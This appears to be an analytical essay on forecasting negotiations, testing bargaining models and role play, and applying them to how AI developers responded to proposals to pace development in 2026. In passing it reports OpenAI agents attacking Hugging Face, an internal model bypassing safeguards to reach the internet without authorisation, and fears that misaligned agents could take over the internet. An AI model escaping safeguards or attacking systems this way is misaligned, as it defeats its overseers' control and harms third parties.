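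Organisers could get more evidence from each run, without changing the game, by having every player privately estimate before each decision the probability that each rival would accept the limit. The umpire could later compare these estimates with the secret orders. Over many runs, the comparisons would show whether players trust each other too little or too much, and whether inspections correct the error.

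## Predicting the outcome of a negotiation: methods and their record

In a real negotiation, unlike a scenario exercise, a forecaster usually learns only what the parties decided, but that is enough to score a forecast made in advance. Researchers have scored forecasts from formal models, people using their own judgement, and role-players acting out the negotiation. The best-known formal model comes from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University who has applied it to government and business negotiations since the 1980s.

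### Position, capability and salience

*A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes the author's original "expected utility" model and a more complex successor. The original uses three numbers for each party, usually estimated by experts on the parties. A party's position is the outcome it asks for, placed on a scale. Its capability is how far it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could. Its salience is how much of that influence it is willing to use on the issue.

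Suppose five AI developers are negotiating over how long to delay their next models. Each developer's weight is its capability multiplied by its salience.

| Developer | Delay it favours (months) | Capability | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| C | 6 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.160 |
| D | 9 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.090 |
| E | 12 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

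The weighted mean is 4.2 months. The weighted median is the position at which the weights, added up from the shortest delay, pass 0.3675, half their total of 0.735. A and B together have 0.395, so the median is B's position, 2 months.

If A cares less than the expert thinks, and its true salience is 0.4, the mean rises to 5.3 months, but the median triples to 6 months, which is C's position. The median doesn't move until A's salience falls below about 0.72, so a forecaster who tried only small corrections would think the estimate was robust. A also has a reason to exaggerate how much it cares, since that makes a short delay look more likely.

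### Challenges between pairs

The original model uses the median as a reference point and then calculates who would put pressure on whom. The calculation below follows *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model* (Scholz, Calbert and Smith, 2011), which reconstructs the model from Bueno de Mesquita's publications.

Each party considers challenging each of the others to adopt its position. The rival resists with a probability equal to its salience, s, and otherwise gives in. If it resists, the challenger wins with probability P. Let d be the distance between the two positions as a share of the whole scale. For a party that is neutral towards risk, winning is worth 2d and losing −2d. If nothing would change without a challenge, the challenge is worth

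(1 − s)2d + s[P(2d) − (1 − P)(2d)] = 2d[1 − 2s(1 − P)].

For A and E, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Every party backs whichever side is nearer its own position, with a force equal to its weight times the difference in distance. A adds 0.27 × 12 = 3.24 to its own side and B adds 0.125 × 8 = 1.00. D adds 0.54 to E's side and E adds 1.08. C is halfway between them and backs neither.
2. A's chance of winning is 4.24/5.86, or 72%.
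3. A and E are at opposite ends of the scale, so d is 1. Challenging E is worth 1.00 to A, while challenging A is worth −0.60 to E.
4. Both results favour A, so E makes a concession. The model sets its size at 0.60/1.00 of the distance between them, and E moves from 12 months to 4.8.

If A's salience is really 0.4, its chance of winning falls to 60% and it is also more likely to give in without resisting. A challenge is then worth 0.56 to A and 1.04 to E. Each expects to gain, so the model predicts a conflict with an uncertain result instead of a concession by E.

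The model repeats this for every pair. Each party then accepts the offer that requires it to move least, and the next round starts from the new positions. The full version also estimates each party's attitude to risk from how much the others would expect to gain by challenging it. The forecast is the median position after the last round.

### What others could rebuild

Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owns the computer code, and he says he has published enough of the mathematics for anyone to build something close to it. Scholz and colleagues found the equations spread over decades of papers, with changing notation, missing definitions and some errors. They found no public account of how he collects information from experts and turns it into numbers. This is a serious gap because changing one of those numbers can triple a forecast.

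The reconstruction reproduced most of a 1994 example in which ten European countries disagreed about how many years to delay emission standards for medium-sized cars. Two published charts showed which countries expected to gain from challenging each other, and the reconstruction put every country that could be compared in the right quadrant. A third chart matched only when assuming that the original had mislabelled Luxembourg's view as the Netherlands'.

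But they had to guess the probability that a rival keeps its position if nobody challenges it. Bueno de Mesquita has used both 1 and 0.5. A value of 1 reproduced the charts, whereas 0.5 moved Greece and Belgium into different quadrants. With either value, the reconstruction's results differed greatly from those published for another example in 1997.

The published forecast for the car standards was a wait of 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the talks went on a little longer, and the countries settled on 8.83. Both forecasts were closer than the weighted mean of the same inputs, 7.4, or the weighted median, 7. But in the reconstruction, the median was 8.4 after one round, 9.9 after each of the next four, and then 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6, so the accuracy of such a forecast depends on when the modeller stops. The 1994 publication reported the outcome together with the forecast, so it can't show how well the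 stopping rule would have worked when the outcome was still unknown.

### Where the 90% comes from

Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling* reported that two independent evaluations, one by academics and one by the CIA, had found about 90% of Bueno de Mesquita's predictions accurate. The CIA figure comes from Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst whose evaluations covered more than 1,700 cases. Bueno de Mesquita concedes that the figure's meaning is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy.

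Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right in about 90% of cases. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, replies that Feder scored the forecasts by two standards. The model and the analysts both came close to the outcome 90% of the time, but the model was exactly right in about 60% of cases and the analysts half as often. When the two disagreed, according to Feder, the model was right. If Feder's scoring was sound, the model added precision to what the analysts already knew, which is a smaller contribution than "90% accurate" suggests.

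The psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for showing how poorly experts forecast political events, objected more broadly that a forecaster can be right 90% of the time by predicting that it won't rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita answers with a list of questions that the CIA and others put to the model, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These were hard questions, but the value of a 90% record depends on how often "nothing will change" would have been right across all 1,700 cases. The record is a modest improvement if that rate was 85%, and remarkable if it was 40%. Neither of Bueno de Mesquita's papers gives the rate.

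He published some of his forecasts before the events they predicted. In 1984 he named Khamenei and Rafsanjani as the men best placed to dominate Iranian politics, with a slight advantage to Khamenei. In 1989 Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani became president. In a book manuscript he submitted in 2008, he also predicted that the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit would fail. That forecast is the closest to a shared safety measure, since the summit sought costly restraint from many rivals. But he judged the result himself, and a few successes don't show how many of his published forecasts failed. He says hundreds are available for anyone to check.

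Bueno de Mesquita also tested his newer model against the simple forecast that nothing would change. The model used data from 1980 on about 100 countries to predict how democratic each would be in every year to 2008, on a scale of 0 to 100. In the 1980s its average error was 16 points, against 8 for the simple forecast. In the 1990s it was 20 against 26, and after 2000 it was 19 against 29. The model's advantage came from predicting change, though even in the 1990s its median error was larger than the simple forecast's. He ran the test after the fact, and although the inputs were from 1980, he estimated one of them with a theory that he and a colleague published in 2009, so nobody could have made the same forecast in 1980.

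### Simple averages and European Union decisions

Tetlock also pointed out that averaging several opinions usually beats an individual expert, so a model that beats experts may only be averaging. Robert Thomson and colleagues made it possible to check this with a large study of European Union decisions, *The European Union Decides* (2006). They collected expert estimates of the members' positions on 162 issues and how much each issue mattered to them, then tested several bargaining models on these estimates. Christopher Achen, one of the contributors, found that the weighted mean of the opening positions did at least as well as any of the elaborate models.

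Bueno de Mesquita later reran the comparison with his newer model. It adds a number for resolve, which is how strongly a party prefers holding its position to reaching an agreement. It also gives the parties hidden types, like those in Harsanyi's games. Each party is unsure whether its rival would rather coerce than compromise, and whether the rival would fight back if coerced. The party starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance and updates its beliefs as the rival acts. When he removed this uncertainty, the forecasts became less accurate, which suggests that hidden types matter. But the model still assumes that every party knows the others' positions, capabilities, salience and resolve.

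The table gives the mean error on a scale of 0 to 100, with the median error in brackets. Where he tried two measures of influence, the table uses the results from the one that counts all member states as equally influential.

| Method | All 162 issues | 37 issues with no existing policy to fall back on | 9 further issues with estimates of resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 (20.5) | 29.4 (10.0) | 21.5 (18.5) |
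| Weighted median of opening positions | 28.2 (20.0) | 19.8 (5.0) | 29.4 (20.0) |
| Weighted mean of opening positions | 22.5 (14.4) | 19.4 (8.6) | 11.8 (12.5) |
| Newer model | 22.8 (12.7) | 16.9 (8.2) | 8.9 (7.7) |

On the full set, the original model did slightly worse than the median of the opening positions, so calculating challenges and concessions did not improve the prediction. The weighted mean did much better than either. It is also less sensitive to errors in the inputs. In the example of the five developers, misreading A's salience changed the mean by about a month and the median by four months.

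Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is an unfair test of his models. Its members bargain with each other constantly, trade favours across issues and rarely coerce each other, while his models are about coercion. The 37 issues without an existing policy are closer to the situations he had in mind, and his newer model has the lowest mean error on them. It does better still on the nine issues for which experts had estimated resolve.

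These are reasonable grounds for more tests, but they don't yet establish that the newer model is better. Nine issues is a small sample. When he gave every party the same middling resolve on those nine, the model's mean error rose from 8.9 to 22.2, almost twice that of the weighted mean. Its advantage therefore depends on knowing each party's resolve, which a party that wants concessions will try to hide. The comparison also depends on how influence is measured. Thomson's project had used a measure that gave larger states more influence on issues that a majority could decide. With that measure, the weighted mean had lower mean and median errors than the newer model across all 162 issues.

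An elaborate model can do better, however. In 2010 Gerald Schneider and colleagues reported that a different bargaining model, which takes salience into account, had a mean error of 19.5 on the same 162 issues, three points lower than the weighted mean's.

### Game theorists, students and role-players

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, tested how well people could predict the decisions made in real conflicts. The study used descriptions of the conflicts, some of them from earlier research, each with a list of possible decisions. Game theorists and students each picked the decision they thought most likely. Other students role-played the people involved, and the decision they reached counted as a forecast. A forecast was accurate only if it matched what had happened.

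In predicting the outcomes of six conflicts, game theorists were right 37% of the time, students using their own judgement 28%, and role-players 64%. The game theorists' advantage over the students came almost entirely from one conflict in which the parties did not interact. In the other five, the game theorists scored 28% and the students 27%.

Two sets of commentators suggested that game theory might suit some types of conflict better than others. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, therefore looked up the types that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasting research and added three new cases. The table gives the percentage of accurate forecasts for these three and the five earlier conflicts with interaction. "Chance" is the expected score from choosing at random from the list.

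| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay claim | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Plan to sell appliances in supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telecoms takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment decision at a steel company | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
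| Iraq and Syria's dispute over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the new conflicts than on the old ones, but over all eight they did no better than the students and barely better than chance. Role-players were more accurate than the game theorists on all eight conflicts, which would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening if the two methods were equally good. Game theorists who had more experience or spent longer on the task were no more accurate. People who attended talks on the subject had expected game theorists to do better than role-players, with median guesses of 50% accuracy for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

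One reason may be that people don't reason as far ahead as an equilibrium requires. Tetlock describes a *Financial Times* contest in which readers chose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was the one closest to two thirds of the average. If everyone reasoned perfectly, everyone would choose 0, but the winning number was about 18. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the readers were playing a different game, because so many could tie at 0 that it made sense to choose something higher. He shows that four or five steps of reasoning lead to roughly 18. His explanation may be correct, but he worked it out after the result was known, and a forecaster needs to know the number of steps beforehand.

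Role-players don't have to calculate how far others will reason, because they interact directly with people playing the other parties. Green gives the example of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the resulting prediction because it was so unlike what they expected, but it turned out to be right.

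Green's studies also have limits. He defined game theory as what game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. His volunteers were unpaid, most spent less than an hour on each forecast, and they had only a short description of each conflict. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a formal model with carefully estimated inputs would forecast. Neither Green nor Bueno de Mesquita tested role-playing and the expected-utility model on the same conflicts. When Green compiled the new descriptions, he already knew how the conflicts had ended and could have included hints by accident. But everyone read the same descriptions, and it is hard to imagine hints that would help only the role-players.

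Designers of AI exercises can cite this record in support of role play, but it covers single decisions from short lists, made soon after the events described. Players in an exercise that covers several years of AI development make dozens of linked decisions, and an early mistake affects all the later ones. The closest equivalent to Green's method would be to act out one meeting about one proposal many times, with different players. Repetition helped in his studies, where combining the role-players' forecasts for each conflict gave the right answer in seven of the eight.

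### A fair test on AI developers

The European comparisons don't apply directly to AI developers, because an EU decision binds every member and a single number can therefore describe the outcome. A company can refuse a voluntary delay of 4.2 months even if that is the weighted mean. Developer A, which wants no delay, may stay out, and its refusal may lead B to refuse as well. A useful forecast would therefore give the probability that each company joins on specified terms, with and without particular rivals.

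Somebody has to define the terms of a forecast before the companies answer. "Will company C support a pause?" is too vague, because support could mean praising the idea, promising to pause if everyone else does, or stopping a training run. A better question is whether C will commit in writing, by a stated date, to train no model above a given size for three months. The question should say whether a conditional promise counts, and someone other than the forecaster should judge the answer. If the forecast comes from a formal model, the modeller should record the inputs, the equations, every setting and the rule for stopping in advance. Otherwise the modeller could choose among them after seeing the outcome.

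The forecasts should also stay sealed until the companies have answered. In an assurance game, a respected forecast that A will refuse gives the others a reason to refuse, so publishing it could make it come true.

A simple baseline for judging forecasts could be that no company will join, or that each will do what it did last time. Tetlock suggests prediction markets as a benchmark, which would work if a market covered exactly the same outcome. The Brier score is a common way to compare forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of joining and the outcome, which counts as 1 for joining and 0 for refusing, so lower scores are better.

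Suppose a forecaster gives the five companies probabilities of 60%, 50%, 30%, 20% and 10% of joining, while the simple forecast gives each of them 10%. If the first two join, the forecaster scores 0.11 and the simple forecast 0.33. If nobody joins, the forecaster scores 0.15 and the simple forecast 0.01. A single negotiation could therefore make either look much better than the other. Because the five companies' answers are not independent, a convincing record would need many separate proposals, including minor ones such as sharing test results. But companies' responses to minor proposals may not predict how they would respond to a costly pause.

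Some forecasts about AI agreements already exist, but not all of them meet these standards. The AI Futures Project's writers recorded their forecast in advance, giving their *AI 2040* plan "or something like it" a 5–20% chance. With that wording, people could disagree about whether the forecast had come true if governments adopted a weaker slowdown.

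## What AI developers did when safety measures were proposed

Frontier AI companies have already had several chances to support or refuse a slower pace of development. Their responses can be used to check the models' assumptions, and they show how hard it is to infer what a company wants from what it says. They can't be used to determine which forecasting method works best, because nobody registered forecasts beforehand.

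### Promises and conditional offers

In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models before release and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks within them. Each company chose its own limits, so it could keep the promise and still race its rivals to build more capable models. Neither set of promises depended on what rivals did.

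At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh take the exchange to suggest that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did the same.

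However, companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so this preference doesn't settle the key question of whether a company would still hold back once it knew that its rivals had. Hassabis's answer addresses that question more directly, but a company that planned to race while its rivals held back would have good reason to give the same answer.

Semafor reported that in February Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles a result in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is, provided its rivals can see its capability.

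On 4 June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. According to Axios, this made it the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Felstead quotes its conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It left those terms open, so its rivals had no definite agreement to sign.

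### From the July attack to the White House

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training.

The employees' petition described earlier, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in the same month. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. A company could support the petition's request without changing its own plans. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

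Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further on 12 September. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was as badly misaligned as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
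2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one it could take alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. But according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

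On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement with four layers of controls and audits. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee these measures.

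The Accord sets no penalties and, as Gan stresses, no limit on speed. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also names no common auditor or testing method, so good reports on two companies may not mean the same thing. The signatories agreed to meet to establish standards, which could eventually solve that problem. The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), makes each company responsible for its own technology. No company's duties depend on what the others do, so the Accord is more like six separate promises than a conditional pact.

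Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step". He and Amodei both signed it, although they disagreed about whether the industry needed to slow down. We can therefore infer little from a signature about how a company would respond to a speed limit.

### What the companies carried out

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has made the most progress. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person team has company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

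METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that carries out narrower reviews, does need permission to publish them.

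Outside testers have usually examined a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in the question, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but a test of a finished model still can't prevent harm that the model did during development.

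thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises the commitment but says that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off between transparency and security in arms control. Anthropic describes information about its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, but a rival would need some of it to check that Anthropic was keeping to a speed limit. METR could examine this information and report only whether Anthropic had complied, but there is no agreed limit to check against.

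Anthropic and OpenAI have also held back some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, from November to January. He said the delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve the model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has continued smaller-scale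 internal research, which will make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it can still use it for safety and security research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. If a company trained such a model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the time between models, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up a third to a half.

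On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligent systems may surpass human intelligence and requiring safeguards at each successive threshold. OpenAI also called for common standards so that companies taking longer to test their systems would not lose out to faster ones.

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hassabis's support for pacing may still have been sincere, since Google may have trained the models before September and Amodei's proposal didn't require companies to stop training or releasing models. By early December, the companies had introduced outside evaluation and some restraint of their own, but they had no joint limit on speed.

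### Which game does this look like?

In both simple games, a company that expects its rivals to race does best by racing too. Anthropic's delay fits neither game very well, because no rival had promised to delay anything in return.

A short delay can make sense for a company that cares only about itself. In Gan's calibration, if three companies are equally advanced and one finishes six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 31%. Its expected payoff falls by just under 4%, which includes the loss from getting everything later. The company would accept that loss if the delay raised the chance of avoiding a disaster from 50% to 52%, even if no rival also delayed. Gan set the importance of arriving first to match an assumed scenario, so the true loss could be much larger. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few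 months apart.

OpenAI's pauses came after incidents involving its own systems. Another escape could have led to lawsuits, lost customers or stricter regulation. In June, the president had already ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release. OpenAI therefore had reasons to pause whether or not its rivals did.

Anthropic said it would extend its delay if it wasn't satisfied with its own security and alignment work by January. It didn't offer to extend the delay if OpenAI or Google joined in, or threaten to end it if they sped up. If these pauses were part of a reciprocal strategy, we would expect their length to depend on what rivals did.

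Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators looks more reciprocal, because it followed a rival's move and concerned the same measure. But companies may also copy each other's safety practices to compete for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, and thezvi worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. If Amodei is right, some safety measures give a company an advantage over its rivals, and the first company to adopt one doesn't need a promise that others will follow.

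This probably works better for outside evaluations than for limits on development speed. A recruit may prefer a company that lets METR evaluate its models, and the company can do that without falling behind its competitors. The table compares how well three explanations account for the main responses.

| Response | Cautious but distrusts its rivals | Would race whatever rivals did | Reducing its own risks |
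|---|---|---|---|
| Says it would pause if rivals did | Expected | Expected, because talk is cheap | Possible |
| Signs the Accord | Expected | Expected, because it can keep its speed | Expected |
| Admits outside evaluators | Expected | Possible | Expected |
| Pauses after its own incident | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| Delays training with no promise from rivals | Unlikely | Unlikely | Expected |
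| Refuses a pause that rivals have verifiably accepted | Unlikely | Expected | Possible |

The case in the last row would best distinguish a cautious company from a committed racer, but no company has yet had to decide whether to join a pause that its rivals had already accepted and could prove they were keeping. The explanations can also overlap. A company could pause to reduce its own risks and still be willing to go much further if others joined.

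The gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require is similarly ambiguous. A cautious company would do a little alone and more if its rivals had to do the same. A company that wanted to appear cautious might also take a small step and call for a larger one that it didn't expect Congress to require.

### What a rival can learn from public agreement

Suppose Google initially thinks Anthropic is equally likely to be cautious or a committed racer. The next table uses invented probabilities to show how much Google should learn from different actions by Anthropic.

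| What Anthropic does | Chance if cautious | Chance if a racer | Google's new estimate that it is cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a slower pace | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Admits outside evaluators | 80% | 50% | 62% |
| Delays training, with no selfish reason to do so | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Delays training, but may be protecting its own secrets | 30% | 20% | 60% |

In the first worked example, a cautious company restrained itself only if it was at least two-thirds sure that its rival would do the same. An endorsement from Anthropic doesn't make Google nearly that sure. A costly delay could, assuming that a cautious Anthropic would always show restraint, but not if Google thought a committed racer was almost as likely as a cautious company to delay, for security reasons. Rivals therefore learn less from a delay when the company has good private reasons for it, though the delay may still improve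 safety.

It's also hard to tell which outcomes a leader is comparing. In January Amodei said he would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI offers great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

The two statements may be consistent, since the first assumed that everyone would pause and the second was partly about states that might not. But the benefits of AI and the possibility of building it safely would be reasons against a pause even if every country joined. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects he would not. A leader could support six weeks of joint restraint, be unsure about a year, and oppose an indefinite stop. A modeller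 needs to know how the company ranks each of these, but can't tell from a statement about "a pause" which one the speaker means.

The record up to December can't establish whether the companies were cautious but distrusted each other or were committed to racing. Either kind of company would probably have kept developing before anyone offered a verifiable agreement. Suppose the chance of no joint slowdown by December was 90% if the companies were cautious but distrustful, and 100% if they were committed to racing. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would, after seeing no slowdown, lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 47%.

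A better test of whether a company wants to race would be a binding offer with a clear limit, a way to check compliance and legal permission to sign. The antitrust risk is one reason even sincere companies might not have tried to negotiate such an agreement. If the government removed that risk and a company still refused after its rivals had accepted, that would be better evidence that it wanted to race. Even then, it might have refused because it distrusted the inspectors or thought the danger was small.

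### A company is more than one player

Most of the models treat a company as a single decision-maker, but the July letter came from employees. Some of those employees went further than the letter. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared the coming growth in AI capability to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Altman also supported pacing, but he has to answer to OpenAI's board and investors.

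Customers and shareholders can discourage companies from adopting safety measures. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that talk of pacing had unsettled some of the companies' customers. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, in the largest public offering in history. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days later. The company now has public shareholders, who may care more about its market position than its founders do. The Accord, however, requires each signatory to make a board committee responsible for overseeing its safety controls.

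If a company's policy depends on which of these groups has the most influence, its type can change during an agreement. A good record of compliance is then less useful for predicting what the company will do after a new chief executive takes over or investors lose patience. An agreement would therefore need regular checks even if every company was sincere when it signed.

Divided companies may also find it harder to cheat. Suppose a secret training run involves 200 employees, each with a 1% chance of exposing it in a given month. If they act independently, the run has only a 13% chance of staying secret for a month. A loyal team or a smaller project could keep the secret for much longer. But staff who oppose racing could shorten the detection lag, which makes pacing easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

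### Leaders disagree about the danger

According to the essay on the AI race and the prisoner's dilemma, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. Amodei thinks the risk depends on how companies build the technology and how societies govern it, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. His estimate might therefore be low if everyone develops carefully and much higher in a race. A single published figure is hard to use in the models because they need a separate probability for each case.

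Leaders' policies don't reliably reveal their estimates either. In January Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would cause civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that his approach to regulation at the time, with transparency rules first and binding rules later, didn't match the urgency of his warnings. He may have been less worried than he sounded, or he may have thought Congress wouldn't pass anything stronger. In either case, an observer who inferred his beliefs only from his proposals might underestimate how far he would go if a stricter law became possible.

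Two leaders who agree on the danger could still disagree about the best speed if they expect different benefits from AI. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A leader who believes that has more to lose from delay than one who expects AI to bring only commercial profits.

If leaders disagree about how great the danger is, the models' predictions about monitoring change more than their other predictions. Detecting cheating faster can't persuade Zuckerberg to accept a slowdown if he thinks the industry doesn't need one, though a law could bind Meta whether or not he agreed.

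### Rivals cannot see each other's best models

Several of the models assume that companies can see each other's capabilities, or at least know how long news of an advance takes to reach them. In practice, companies choose when to reveal what their internal systems can do. On 7 April Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 30 November it said that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm in the area of cryptography that underlies two major encryption standards. Rivals learned of these abilities only when Anthropic announced them.

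A pause in releases could widen this gap. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused new frontier releases until it is better at detecting misuse. This may protect the public, but it also keeps rivals from testing the models to see how far Anthropic has progressed. If rivals assume Anthropic is still racing internally, they have less reason to slow down.

A long gap makes pacing harder to sustain. If the gap also changes over time, a lag estimated from past releases could make an agreement look safer than it is. Embedded evaluators could fix this by reporting on internal models before release, but the reports would need to cover speed as well as safety and come often enough for rivals to act on them. Even then, disclosure could backfire between companies that were nearly level, as in the one-shot models.

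### New players can enter the game

The Accord covers six American companies, including Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips that the others use. No Chinese developer signed it. Amodei estimates that American labs' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Axios reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with the most advanced American models.

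If American companies were six months ahead and halved their speed, a Chinese developer that kept its pace would catch up in a year, or in six months if the American companies stopped completely. The common rule in Gan's model lasts 69 months, so it would need Chinese participation or some other way to protect the lead. Amodei favours keeping limits on chip exports to China while seeking cooperation on safety. The Chinese developer might also slow down without being asked if it depended on copying American advances.

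Developers outside a pact affect both whether companies sign it and how long it can last. A group of American developers might accept a three-month pause but reject a two-year one, even if they trusted each other completely. A forecaster who modelled only those companies could mistake their concern about outsiders for distrust within the group.

Governments are players too, because they can change the payoffs and the rules. In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Companies that expect new laws may adopt some measures early to influence what those laws require. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier labs would let established companies write the rules and shut out competitors. If he is right, a company could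 support a legal limit on the speed of AI development even though it would willingly race without one.

The assumption that the danger ends when development stops may also fail for open-weight models. A developer that agrees to stop training can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Others, including people who never joined the agreement, can keep using and modifying them. A company then gains less safety by stopping, so the ceiling on development in the basic version of *Racing to Ruin* may not hold.
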